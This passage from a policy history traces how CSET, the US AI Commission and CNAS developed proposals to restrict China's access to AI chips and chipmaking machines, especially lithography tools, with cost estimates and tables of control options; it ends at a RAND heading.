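Manufacturing cost explains little of a new chip's advantage over a fairly recent one, because the 16-nanometre version costs only 1.4 times as much to make as the 5-nanometre version. The larger saving is in electricity, since smaller transistors use less of it. If efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, a 2020 chip needs roughly a third of the electricity of a 2015 chip for the same work. Overall, the 2015 chip might cost two or three times as much to make and run.

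Khan and Mann give a larger headline figure, saying that older AI chips cost at least ten times as much overall. That figure must refer to chips from well before 2015. This is consistent with Khan's brief, which counts everything at 16 nanometres and below as state of the art, but a reader could easily take the claim to mean that only the newest chips are good enough.

The manufacturing estimates also contain errors. Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, checked them against his own company's commercial models. He said Khan and Mann assumed the same cost structure for every generation, although a factory's costs fall by more than half once it has written off its equipment. He also found that their rate for writing off equipment did not match TSMC's accounts. He concluded that their 90-nanometre prices were too low and their 5-nanometre prices too high, though neither was off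 by a factor of ten. Jones sells a rival product, but his corrections strengthen Khan and Mann's case because they make old technology look even more expensive relative to new.

A bigger limitation is that the model uses a chip's production cost, which is far below what customers pay. Nvidia charged $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 and $34,000 for the H100 in 2022, according to the research group Epoch AI. At those prices, electricity is a smaller part of the total, and a company that owns old chips has less reason to replace them.

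At real prices, new chips are still better value than very old ones. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* compares the P100 with Nvidia's recent GB300, which costs about 5.5 times as much but performs about 200 times as well, making it about 37 times as cost-effective. But some of this gain comes from better design, so the comparison does not show how much a country would lose by having only old factories.

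Design seems to matter more than manufacturing, judging by Khan's own numbers. His brief attributes a gain of at least 10 times to recent manufacturing technology and another 10 to 1,000 times to specialised design, for a combined 100 to 10,000 times. A country with good designers and old factories would lose the manufacturing gain but keep the design gain. Matheny had told the Commerce Department that chip designs are easy to steal and that many people have the expertise to produce them.

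### Many old chips instead of a few new ones

Khan and Mann foresaw that a government could respond to controls by using more of the old chips, and they in effect use their cost model to address this. They write that without state-of-the-art AI chips it is "virtually impossible" to develop and deploy cutting-edge AI. A tenfold cost does not establish that, because if a system costs $10 million to train on new chips, a determined government could pay $100 million to train it on old ones.

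The penalty for using less efficient chips matters much more at today's scale. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts of power, so a machine with the same performance and a tenth of the efficiency would need about 3,000. Khan and Mann's argument from cost is therefore stronger now than when they made it, as long as the leading systems keep growing.

But developers have mostly expanded training in ways that do not require better chips. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that 40 percent of the growth in training computation came from using more chips, about 33 percent from longer runs, and only about 27 percent from better chips.

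Khan later applied similar reasoning to Nvidia's B30A, a weaker version of its flagship B300 that offers half the performance at half the price. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) expected the B30A to give buyers roughly equivalent capabilities, since a buyer can get twice as many chips for the same money. The amount of computation a country can buy for its money therefore matters most, and a control that limits only the power of each chip leaves a large gap.

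### Renting chips, or making them at home

The last step in Khan and Mann's argument is that few countries can make the necessary chips. Khan estimated in his brief that the factories able to make state-of-the-art chips had 8.5 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity, and that American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms controlled nearly all of these factories. Khan and Mann acknowledged that a Chinese firm had recently gained a small amount of comparable capacity, and warned that the advantage could disappear.

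A Chinese company can rent chips abroad, so even complete control over who owns them does not determine who uses them. Matheny's letter, Flynn's paper and Khan's brief do not mention renting.

The possibility of renting computing power weakens the argument less than the other objections do, because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer, while a seller cannot recall a chip after shipping it. Renting also fits Flynn's aim of keeping China's AI dependent on suppliers in democratic countries. To deny China the computation altogether, the law would have to cover rentals as well.

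Matheny and Flynn were more worried that China would replace American chips with its own. Both cite the American ban on selling Intel's Xeon processors for TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. Its builders switched to a locally designed processor, and TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world for two years. Matheny and Flynn say that Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and that the Chinese chip industry gained both the money and the experience. Allen instead concluded from the Xeon restrictions that shell companies could get around them.

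For this reason, neither Matheny nor Flynn wanted a general ban on selling AI chips to China at the time. Matheny called AI chips "not currently desirable points of export control". Flynn thought broad chip controls would backfire unless the United States first restricted chipmaking equipment, and until then he would accept only narrow controls on particular uses and users. Both recommended starting with the equipment. A few firms in democratic countries make it, and it is too large, fragile and expensive to smuggle easily.

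## Where in the chip supply chain did CSET say China could be held back?

CSET proposed restricting China's access to the machines that make chips, above all the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Between January 2019 and January 2021, its researchers developed this idea from a few paragraphs in Matheny's letter into a detailed plan. The United States and its allies would stop selling China the machines needed for advanced chips but keep selling it the chips themselves for peaceful commercial uses. China would have to keep buying its best chips from democracies, which could refuse to supply its military and surveillance agencies.

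### From design software to finished chips

In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) looked for chokepoints in the main stages of the chip supply chain. He thought a chokepoint was more reliable if the product was a physical object that is hard to copy or steal, cost a lot, required skills learned only through practice, and came from very few suppliers. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) covers each stage in more detail.

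The first stage is design, in which engineers lay out a chip's circuits using electronic design automation software. American companies had 96 percent of the market for this software, and only their tools could handle every part of designing an advanced chip. Designers also license ready-made components, known as design IP (intellectual property), from firms such as Arm in Britain. These chokepoints were weaker than the market shares suggested, because customers often installed the software on their own computers, where they could pirate it, and Chinese firms could already design chips for the 7-nanometre generation, one behind the most advanced.

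Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that factories need to mass-produce 5-nanometre chips. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon make the older argon fluoride immersion lithography machines, which print chips between 45 and 7 nanometres. American and Japanese firms dominate the markets for most other chipmaking machines, such as those that add layers of material or check for defects.

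The factory also needs photomasks, plates that carry the pattern for one chip design, and photoresists, light-sensitive coatings that receive the pattern. Advanced versions of both come from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Finally, workers assemble, test and package the chips. Khan saw little danger in leaving this work in China because it adds little value and transfers little technology.

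China's spending made chipmaking machines a better target for controls. By 2017, one state fund had spent $12.7 billion on the chip industry. Factories received 65 percent of the money and designers 17 percent, but equipment and materials firms only 8 percent. Because the factories ran on imported machines, China depended more on foreign toolmakers with each factory it built.

### What controls on the machines would do

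*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan 2019) made CSET's first detailed case for controlling lithography. Khan predicted that without foreign machines, Chinese factories would eventually fall back to 90-nanometre chips at best, a technology from 2003. He also thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years, because it lacked engineers with practical experience more than money or blueprints. But he called the analysis preliminary and said it was unclear how long a concerted Chinese effort to acquire the know-how would take.

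The proposal mostly required changing licensing policy rather than law. American and international control lists already included lithography machines for 45 nanometres and below, but officials often approved licences for them. Khan wanted officials to presume denial instead. A few months later, he and Flynn also pointed out that the lists' wording failed to cover the more advanced immersion machines.

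In February 2020, Flynn gave another reason for controlling chipmaking machines before chips. The builders of the TaihuLight supercomputer had replaced Intel's processors with Chinese ones, which SMIC may have made. SMIC had equipped its factories with American machines under a programme that spared it the normal licence review. If it did make the processors, the United States had blocked Intel's chips while selling China the machines to make replacements. Flynn acknowledged that nobody outside the project was sure who had made them.

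In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) then estimated what the controls could achieve. Machines account for up to 80 percent of the cost of building a chip factory according to data from the industry association SEMI, or 57 percent by the Semiconductor Industry Association's estimate. Firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90 percent of the equipment market, and Chinese firms made about 2 percent of the world's equipment.

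Chinese firms owned 15.2 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity. Khan and Flynn calculated that controls on machines for making chips at 45 nanometres and below could reduce that share to 10.6 percent. Adjusted for quality, China's share could fall from 3 percent to 0.2 percent.

The unadjusted figures count all wafers equally, whether their chips are crude or advanced. The adjusted figures count the transistors on those wafers. Khan and Mann estimate that a 5-nanometre wafer holds about six times as many transistors as a 16-nanometre wafer. Most Chinese factories were old, so the adjustment shrinks China's share to a fifth. The controls would remove its newest factories, which made less than a third of its wafers but more than nine-tenths of its transistors.

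The adjustment is rough. Khan and Flynn did not know how much of each generation a factory made, so they assumed it made only the most advanced chips it could make or planned to make. They counted all of SMIC's 14-nanometre capacity this way, although they warned that much of it was "aspirational".

Khan and Flynn also assumed most of what their forecast seems to predict. They supposed that China would lose every factory at 45 nanometres and below, then worked out what would be left. They expected the losses to happen gradually, as imported machines wore out and Chinese firms failed to repair them, but gave no date. Their precedent was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that halted production after the United States restricted it in 2018 and American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their staff. But Jinhua was still installing machines in a new factory, so its failure is weak evidence about factories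 that had been running for years.

Including factories owned by foreign companies, China had 22.6 percent of world chipmaking capacity, or 6.1 percent after the adjustment. If the controls exempted the American, Taiwanese and South Korean factories, those shares would fall only to 18 percent and 3.3 percent.

### Khan's options and decision tree

In January 2021, Khan set out 13 options and the order in which to try them. The first goal was to stop China from building advanced chip factories (options 1 to 3). China would then have to import its advanced chips, and the exporting countries could decide who received them (options 6 and 8). If China built the factories anyway, Khan said the exporting countries should try to hold back its chip designers instead (options 4 and 5). China could then make advanced chips but would still need foreign designs, so the exporting countries would have to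 control those designs too (option 7).

| Option | What to control | Main countries needed | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | Advanced lithography machines | Netherlands, Japan | First |
| 1B | Other advanced chipmaking machines | United States, Japan, sometimes others | If the Netherlands refuses |
| 1C | Both groups of machines | United States, Japan, Netherlands, sometimes others | If all of them agree |
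| 2 | Photomasks, photoresists and mask-making machines | United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany, Sweden | In addition to option 1 |
| 3 | Design software adapted to Chinese factories | United States | In addition to option 1 |
| 4A | Design software for Chinese chip designers | United States | If options 1 to 3 fail |
| 4B | Design IP for Chinese chip designers | United States, Britain | If options 1 to 3 fail |
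| 5 | Technical data from advanced factories for Chinese software firms | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | If options 1 to 3 fail |
| 6A | Chips, at the factories that make them | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | Once China depends on imports |
| 6B | Chips made with American or allied machines or software | United States, Japan | Once China depends on imports |
| 6C | Chips containing American or British design IP | United States, Britain | Once China depends on imports |
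| 7 | Design IP for use in Chinese factories | United States and allies | If China has advanced factories but weak designers |
| 8 | Large purchases of cloud computing | United States and other cloud providers' countries | Together with option 6 |

Controlling lithography alone (1A) is the simplest choice. Each type of lithography machine suits particular generations of chips, so officials can set a precise limit. A factory without the lithography machine has no use for the rest of the production line. The Dutch government had already declined in 2019 to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. But it might refuse to restrict the older immersion machines, and China could respond by concentrating its subsidies on lithography.

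Without Dutch cooperation, the United States and Japan could withhold other machines (1B), such as those that etch material one layer of atoms at a time. Khan expected these controls to work for a shorter time, because Chinese toolmakers had made more progress on these machines. Many of the machines serve both old and new factories, so officials would need to judge each licence by the factory receiving the machine. Controlling everything (1C) would force China to develop many machines at once. It would also make American requests more persuasive, since the United States would be giving up sales of its own.

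Controls on materials (2) could take effect faster, because factories use up photoresist and must keep buying it. Khan gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of photoresists and two other chip materials to South Korea in July 2019 and put Samsung's factories at risk. The episode also shows the limits of such pressure. Japan lifted the restriction on photoresists within six months, and South Korean firms began to develop their own version of one of the other materials.

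Option 3 targets the process design kit, a technical description of how a particular factory makes chips. Design software needs this kit to produce designs the factory can manufacture. If American software companies could not accept kits from advanced Chinese factories, those factories would have no designs to make. Khan acknowledged that export controls might not be enough to stop the companies from accepting kits, because the Chinese factory sends information to the American company and may receive none in return.

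He was much less keen on restricting software and design IP for Chinese designers (4A and 4B), which would cost American and British firms revenue and could encourage piracy. Keeping the process design kits of advanced foreign factories from Chinese software firms (5) would have little downside, but it would mainly protect America's lead in design software.

Options 6A to 6C are different legal ways to control the same chips. Under 6A, the countries with advanced chip factories could each license exports, which was the fairest method but required them to agree. Option 6B, the foreign direct product rule, would let the United States act almost alone, because every advanced factory used American machines. TSMC had complied when Washington applied the rule to Huawei in 2020. Khan wanted to reserve it for major security risks because it imposes American law on allies. Option 6C would use the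 de minimis rule, which covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. The government would first have to amend that rule to count a chip's design.

Option 8 deals with cloud access. Khan warned that a Chinese organisation could set up an American shell company and rent the chips it was not allowed to buy. He suggested that cloud companies check the identity of large customers, and that the government require a licence to rent chips whenever the customer would need one to buy them. He left open which law could do this.

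Khan also applied the options to AI. Exporters would report who was buying advanced AI chips and how many. Governments could then refuse buyers who were developing AI for military purposes, or "unsafely or unethically" in a way that might start a race to the bottom on safety. This is close to Open Philanthropy's concern about accidents and arms races, but it appears in one box of a long brief that is mostly about Chinese military power, human rights and secure supplies of chips.

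### Which allies would have to agree

Khan thought the producing countries should impose the controls together or not at all. When the United States alone restricted satellite exports, foreign manufacturers took the customers that American companies could no longer serve. He proposed a new forum of chip-producing countries because the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on dual-use exports, has 42 members, including Russia.

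CSET had already ranked possible partners in *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020). *Agile Alliances* listed ten ways for democracies to cooperate on AI, the third of which was to "exploit hardware chokepoints". It named Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands as the best partners, and suggested that a country might be more willing to join if it sold many of its chips to the United States. By that test, Taiwan and South Korea, the two most important chipmaking partners, looked reluctant. Taiwan sent 48 percent of its chip exports to China and 2 percent to the United States, and South Korea's figures were similar.

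### Where to set the limit, and what it would cost

A stricter limit would leave China with worse chips, but toolmakers would lose more sales. Khan compared four limits, each of which would deny China the machines for one generation of chips and all newer ones. The second column of the table shows how much more the best chips that Chinese factories could still make would cost than 5-nanometre chips of equal capability.

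| Machines denied for | Cost of remaining chips | Toolmakers' lost gross margin | Khan's view of the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $8.2 billion | Moderate, because China already had many such factories |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $6.3 billion | High in at least the near term |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $920 million | High in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm and below | Less than twice | Minimal | Long-lasting, but perhaps too small to matter |

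In 2020 Khan and Flynn gave priority to controls on lithography machines for 45 nanometres and below. Khan later called that the boldest choice and thought a limit of 28 or 16 nanometres would stay effective for longer. The 16-nanometre limit would cost equipment makers especially little in lost sales because China was buying few machines for such chips.

Khan began with a forecast that factories in China would spend $13.2 billion on equipment in 2021. American, Japanese and Dutch firms would receive 94 percent of this. Their gross margin, which is what they keep from sales after paying to make the goods, would be 45 percent of that revenue, or about $5.6 billion a year. He assumed that sales would stay depressed for two years, so controls covering every factory would cost the firms $11.2 billion. Factories at 45 nanometres and below accounted for 73 percent of the spending, which gives the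 $8.2 billion in the table.

The two years are based on the time other countries would need to build replacement factories. A new factory takes about three years, and Khan subtracted one for existing orders, advance notice and early deliveries. After those two years, he expected toolmakers to sell as many machines as before, because the world would still need the same number of chips. When ASML lost its EUV licence, its chief executive had similarly said "we'll ship it to customer C and country D".

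Khan's two-year figure probably understates the loss because it leaves out Chinese subsidies, although he says elsewhere that they encourage extra purchases. By late 2018, China was importing more American chipmaking equipment than Taiwan was, even though Taiwan had more factory capacity. Purchases in other countries would not have fully replaced these.

Khan wanted the government to give the companies research funding equal to their lost margin. He hoped this would win over the companies and allied governments. He also recommended subsidies for new American factories, easier immigration for chip engineers and stricter screening of Chinese investment.

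### Why keep selling the chips?

CSET's researchers wanted to treat chips and chipmaking machines differently partly because a ban would affect their sellers differently. If China cannot build a chip factory, another country can build it and buy the same machines, but no equivalent group of customers would replace Chinese buyers of American chips. Khan warned that broad controls on chips could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry, which used its revenue to stay ahead.

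A ban would also help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who had no other choice. Khan put private Chinese spending on American and allied chips at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, compared with $15 billion in state subsidies to China's chip industry. His spending figure may be too high, since many of those chips leave China inside phones and computers. One estimate in his notes values the chips that stay at less than $100 billion. Even so, the market was probably worth several times as much to Chinese chipmakers as the subsidies.

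The main argument was that a supplier can threaten to cut off a customer only while still selling to it. Matheny had written that America's position in the supply chain "preserves options for future influence", even when the buyers were in non-democratic states. Khan and Flynn expected democracies to use that position selectively. Democracies could refuse to sell chips for weapons or surveillance, which would give other Chinese buyers a reason to follow the rules. In his 2021 brief, Khan listed the buyers to refuse as the Chinese state, supercomputing organisations, human rights violators and anyone working with the military.

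Denying China the machines was meant to preserve this leverage, since a refusal to sell advanced chips would have little effect if China could make its own. As long as it could not, the United States could keep the threat in reserve for years while American companies continued to earn money from Chinese customers. Khan also suggested offering to relax the stricter versions of the machine controls if China ended its subsidies.

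The plan depended on officials being able to tell peaceful buyers from dangerous ones. Khan's proposed reports on chip sales would have helped, but only if buyers were honest about where the chips would end up.

Continued sales could only partly weaken China's desire for its own chip industry. While its companies could still buy most American chips freely, the government was already planning to spend $150 billion over ten years and become independent in chips by 2030. A policy of keeping China dependent, an aim Khan and Flynn stated in their paper's title, gave the government another reason to continue. Selling chips could reduce private demand for Chinese substitutes, but the main obstacle to independence had to be the lack of machines.

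The October 2022 controls restricted both chipmaking machines and the most advanced AI chips, so the argument for continued chip sales became an argument against part of the policy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a Washington think tank, later used that argument to oppose the restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip. ITIF accepted that China's military should not have advanced chips, but argued that blocking the H20 would hurt American firms and speed up China's push for self-sufficiency.

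### How China might respond

Khan considered three ways China could respond. It could restrict exports of raw materials, punish foreign companies, or try harder to replace foreign technology.

China supplied 80 percent of American imports of rare earths, a group of metals used in chipmaking, and processed nearly all of the world's supply. Khan thought other countries could adapt. After China briefly restricted exports in 2010, its share of rare earth mining fell from 97 to 71 percent by 2018 as new mines opened elsewhere. He rated the supply risk for gallium, a metal used in some military and space chips, as moderate because most chips use silicon and other gallium producers had spare capacity.

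Khan also thought China was unlikely to take drastic action against foreign companies. China had created a list of "unreliable" foreign firms in 2020, and in January 2021 it let Chinese companies sue firms that obeyed other countries' export controls. But using these powers aggressively would drive away companies whose investment and expertise China needed. Khan advised the United States to limit the risk of retaliation by keeping its controls narrow, especially on finished chips.

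The third response is the hardest for the plan to deal with. CSET opposed broad controls on chips because they would encourage China to make its own, and controls on machines encourage Chinese toolmakers in the same way. Khan argued that the machines are far harder to copy. ASML sold its first EUV machine in 2010, but the technology was not ready for mass production until 2020. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading lithography firm, planned to introduce an immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips, but Khan expected it to process less than a third as many wafers as the best foreign models.

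Khan also cited the Soviet Union as evidence that controls on machines could work if governments enforced them strictly. In 1986 the CIA estimated that Soviet chipmaking was eight to nine years behind, and that the gap would have been a decade wider without Western technology. But the CIA also found that the Soviet Union had acquired more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment since the early 1970s. That is a warning against relying, as Matheny and Flynn did, on the machines' size and fragility to prevent smuggling.

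Khan estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines and might never succeed. He acknowledged that a surprise was possible and that the timing would depend on what China, the United States and its allies did.

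## What did the congressional AI commission, CNAS and RAND contribute?

In March 2021, two months after Khan published his brief on chip supply chains, the AI Commission advised Congress and the president to deny China the machines for making advanced chips. The advice closely followed Khan's, and the Commission gave it official standing. CNAS had already called for controls on these machines in October 2020, though in more general terms. RAND did its main work on AI chips only after the October 2022 controls.

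### Who was on the Commission

Congress created the AI Commission in a 2018 defence bill. The Washington Times (2021) reports that members of Congress, the secretary of defence and the secretary of commerce chose the commissioners. The commission could not make policy, but its reports went straight to Congress and the executive branch.

The Senate intelligence committee appointed Matheny to one of the seats in 2018, before CSET opened, so he did not owe the seat to CSET or to Open Philanthropy's grant. From January 2019 he was both a commissioner and the head of CSET, whose research the Commission used.

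Chris McGuire was the Commission's director for research and analysis and has also been the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, according to his Council on Foreign Relations profile. He later told The Wire China, a business magazine, that "we realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain". He added that the first Trump administration had shown the United States had the legal tools to cut China off. Gregory Allen told the same magazine that CSET and the Commission were the two most influential institutions outside government working on the policy.

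McGuire was looking back on a policy he had helped write, so he had some reason to stress the Commission's part in it. It is also unclear who drafted the chip recommendations. The Commission's *Staff List* names 29 people in research and analysis, including McGuire, but does not give their duties.

In July 2020, before its final report, the Commission sent Congress 198 pages of recommendations that included stronger export controls and closer screening of foreign investment, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2020). Another law firm, MassPoint, says a Commission report recommended that the United States impose controls on chipmaking equipment both alone and jointly with allies.

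### What it recommended on chipmaking machines

In its final report, the Commission said it wanted the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries" in chips. To keep that lead, it proposed subsidies for American factories and limits on what China could buy. *Technology Protection*, the summary of its chapter on export controls, argued that controls should keep sensitive goods from rivals and also slow their efforts to build their own industries in technologies with military uses.

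The Commission's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all adopt "a policy of presumptive denial of export licenses" for sales of high-end chipmaking equipment to China, particularly EUV and argon fluoride immersion lithography machines. The Commission also wanted to restrict specialised parts for EUV machines, such as light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers, as well as the tools that process photoresist.

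The Commission expected that China would struggle to build factories for the most advanced chips, and that its existing factories for slightly older chips would deteriorate because repairs would become harder. Khan and Flynn similarly forecast that Chinese factories would gradually close as imported machines wore out.

Immersion machines were the new part of the proposal. Van Gerven pointed out in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* that only EUV machines were off limits to Chinese companies at the time.

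But the Commission was not entirely clear about whether it wanted to restrict every immersion machine or only the more sophisticated ones. Van Gerven quotes the final report as recommending controls on equipment "capable of producing chips at the 16nm node and below". The *Blueprint* uses the same limit to describe immersion machines in general, but explains in a note that only the more sophisticated ones can go below 16 nanometres.

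The difference matters because immersion machines can make chips at 45 nanometres and below, and Khan had estimated that a 45-nanometre limit would cost toolmakers far more than a 16-nanometre limit.

Either version would have gone further than the Commission's stated goal. When the Commission reported, TSMC was mass-producing 5-nanometre chips, so a country two generations behind would have been making 10-nanometre chips. A country that could make nothing at 16 nanometres or below would be at least four generations behind. The Commission may have allowed for leaks and Chinese progress, since it described export controls as a way to slow competitors, not to "stop them in their tracks".

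It also proposed that the Commerce and State Departments first assess how well the existing equipment controls were working and whether the Netherlands and Japan would cooperate. They could then consider controls on other machines, such as those that etch a chip one layer of atoms at a time, for which they would need cooperation from Japan and Britain. These steps are close to the first ones in Khan's plan.

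The Commission presented subsidies as part of the same bargain. China accounted for 29 percent of the world's imports of chipmaking equipment between 2014 and 2018, so toolmakers and their governments had a lot to lose from restricting sales there. Newly subsidized American factories would buy equipment, which could make up for some of the lost sales.

### What it recommended on chips

The Commission wanted far lighter controls on AI chips than on the machines that make them. The table compares its proposals for different goods.

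| Goods | Proposal | Main reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI algorithms | No controls | They are widely available, so controls would probably fail |
| General-use chips | No sweeping controls | They would badly damage the American chip industry |
| High-end AI chips | Controls on use in mass surveillance, with reports on all sales to China | To keep American firms out of human rights abuses |
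| EUV and immersion lithography machines | Presumption of denial | To slow China's development of advanced chip factories |
| Other chipmaking machines | Possible controls later | They may be needed if existing controls fail |

Under the AI chip proposal, a company selling to China would have to certify that nobody would use the chips for certain human rights abuses. It would also report to the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter how many chips it had sold and to whom. The rules would apply only to chips above a performance threshold. The Commission did not propose a specific threshold, but said the Commerce Department would have to update it as chips improved.

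The October 2022 controls also used performance thresholds to single out AI chips, but did so to stop sales. Under the Commission's plan, Nvidia could have kept selling the A100 to Chinese companies that made the required promises. The Commission admitted that controls based on use would not stop "determined adversaries", but thought they could deter American companies from knowingly supplying abusers.

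This caution fitted the Commission's general view of trade with China. Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that the Commission rejected "severing all technology commerce". A Commission official, speaking about the equipment controls, told Reuters that China was trying to spread authoritarianism and that "it boils down to semiconductors", according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*.

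The Commission also drafted an executive order for the president to sign, with a three-part test for new export controls:

- They should target chokepoints where they would hurt a competitor's military capabilities more than American industry.
- They should have a clear strategic aim and take account of how long the competitor would need to develop its own version.
- The United States should coordinate them with any ally that can make the same technology.

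The equipment proposal easily passes the first and third parts. For the second, the *Blueprint* gives no estimate of how long China would need to build its own lithography machines, although Khan's brief had offered one.

### Who could write the rules

The Commission doubted that the government could design good controls without help. The 2018 export control law required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed new controls. By March 2021 the department had named none under that provision. Its advisory committee of roughly 20 outside experts on emerging technology did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020.

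The Commission called the delay "unacceptable" and asked for first lists by the end of 2021. It wanted the departments of Commerce, State and the Treasury to hire more technical staff and draw on a network of research centres that already worked for the government. It also wanted the advisory committees to review new rules before they took effect.

These complaints help explain why a few analysts outside government could matter so much. To restrict an immersion lithography machine, officials have to know what it does, who else makes it and which factories need it. By January 2021, CSET had published this information in a form that a licensing office could use, which few others had done.

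### How much the Commission took from CSET

The *Blueprint* cites Khan's brief twice in its section on chipmaking equipment, once to support its account of what each lithography machine can produce and once to support its choice of further machines to consider. In all, the notes to the export control chapter cite five CSET publications and nothing from CNAS or RAND.

The two institutions shared people besides Matheny. The Commission thanked Andrew Imbrie, lead author of CSET's *Agile Alliances*, as an outside contributor. It also thanked Paul Scharre of CNAS, but its list does not show what either of them worked on.

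The Commission was therefore not a second, independent source for the idea of controlling chipmaking machines, which Khan and Matheny had both argued for in 2019. It added the authority of a body created by Congress and made choices that Khan had left open. Khan compared four limits and 13 options, while the Commission recommended a particular set of machines, named the two allies that had to agree and drafted the order for the president.

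### Testimony to Congress

Matheny, of CSET, also took the proposal to Congress, testifying on 10 September 2020 at a House Budget Committee hearing about AI, the workforce and the economy. His written testimony, *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce* (Matheny, 2020), covered the benefits of AI, the sources of America's lead, federal support for research and the supply of advanced chips.

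Export controls take up one sentence of the fourth point. Matheny wanted the United States and its allies to invest in joint research and enforce "multilateral export controls on the semiconductor manufacturing equipment needed to produce advanced chips". He said the allies together produced more than 90 percent of this equipment, and cited Khan and Flynn's paper. He did not propose controls on AI chips. VentureBeat's *Congress probes how AI will impact U.S. economic recovery* quotes him telling the committee that China would find it very difficult to catch up "if we play our cards right".

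Most of his advice was about helping American research and industry. He asked for more immigration by skilled scientists, cheaper computing for small companies and subsidies for American chip factories. He also wanted federal money for AI safety, security and testing, because private companies were likely to spend too little on them.

Khan testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 17 March 2021, about two weeks after the Commission's final report. In *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China*, Khan (2021) warned that China would become the world's largest chip manufacturer if current trends continued. He told senators to fund new factories and to "tighten multilateral export controls on chip manufacturing equipment". He said the United States could not rely on acting alone because no single country controlled all the inputs.

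Khan then addressed the safety of AI itself, calling AI systems "fragile and error-prone" and saying that using them in critical systems without proper checks posed grave risks. He wanted the United States to work on safety with its allies and to look for ways to cooperate with competitors, including China, to "avoid races to the bottom". His notes on this point cite a CSET paper and a CNAS report by Scharre and Michael Horowitz on reducing the risk of conflict over AI. He thanked Helen Toner, among other colleagues, for comments.

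This is unusually direct evidence that Khan, one of the main people who wrote the chip proposals, held both concerns at once. But he justified export controls to the senators by saying that democracies needed to lead in chips and make sure that people used them for good. He did not say that the controls would prevent AI accidents, and he presented cooperation with China on safety as a separate policy.

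That July, a third CSET researcher, Hunt (2021), testified to a House subcommittee that funding the proposed chip subsidies was an important step in strengthening America's position.

Lawmakers in both chambers heard CSET's argument at the hearings within a year. But the October 2022 controls did not require new legislation, because the 2018 law had already given the executive branch the necessary powers. The testimony probably did more to build support for subsidies, which Congress had to approve, and to make equipment controls a familiar idea.

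### CNAS before and after the rule

CNAS published its main early proposal on chip controls in *Common Code* (2020), a plan for an alliance of democracies on technology policy. Martijn Rasser of CNAS was the first listed author, and his co-authors included researchers from think tanks in Germany and Japan. Schmidt Futures supported the project, according to *Addressing the China Challenge to Democratic Technology Policy*, an announcement by MERICS, the German partner. Schmidt was therefore chairing the AI Commission while his philanthropic venture was helping CNAS develop advice on some of the same subjects.

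The alliance would start with ten countries and the European Union, which would have no vote. One of its top priorities would be protecting critical technologies, and CNAS suggested that members begin by aligning their export controls on chipmaking equipment. It argued that restricting sales to China would be an effective way to keep an advantage in making chips. It also proposed that members build chip factories together, since each could cost $10 billion to $20 billion.

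The proposal came six months after Khan and Flynn's paper and was much less specific. The recommendations do not name a type of machine or set a limit in nanometres. They treat chips as one concern among many, alongside telecoms networks, technical standards and surveillance.

The alliance's design could also have made it harder to agree on controls. Decisions would at first require consensus, so any voting member could have blocked them. The Netherlands and Japan, whose toolmakers had the most to lose, were on the list. Taiwan was missing from it, although CSET had ranked Taiwan among the best partners for using hardware chokepoints.

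Rasser also worried about badly designed controls. In February 2021 he warned that outdated American rules gave foreign companies a reason to stop buying American components, so that they could sell freely to China (reported in 3D InCites' *Revamping U.S. Export Controls to Benefit the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*, 2021). The warning applies to any control that covers American technology abroad, including the foreign direct product rule that the government used in October 2022.

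CNAS therefore supported controls on the machines before October 2022, but did not originate the idea or work out the details. It received its first large AI grant from Open Philanthropy in July 2022. According to The Wire China, President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, so the grant came too late to fund research that could have persuaded him.

CNAS published more specialised work on AI chips after the controls took effect. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) dealt with enforcement. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) examined security features that manufacturers could build into chips to help governments check or limit how buyers used them. Both addressed problems that the controls had created or exposed as buyers looked for ways around them.

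CNAS researchers also repeatedly stressed the need for allies. CNAS (2023) argued that the United States could no longer control technology alone as it once had with civilian nuclear power. In July 2025, CNAS (2025) predicted that the controls would help widen America's lead in AI if current technical trends continued. Two months later, CNAS (2025) called for continuous monitoring of the chips China was still allowed to buy.

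That December, CNAS (2025) reported that Chinese chipmakers were using immersion lithography machines to make chips "uncomfortably close to the cutting edge". It called the lack of restrictions on these machines a loophole. The AI Commission had wanted to deny China this type of machine in 2021.

### RAND

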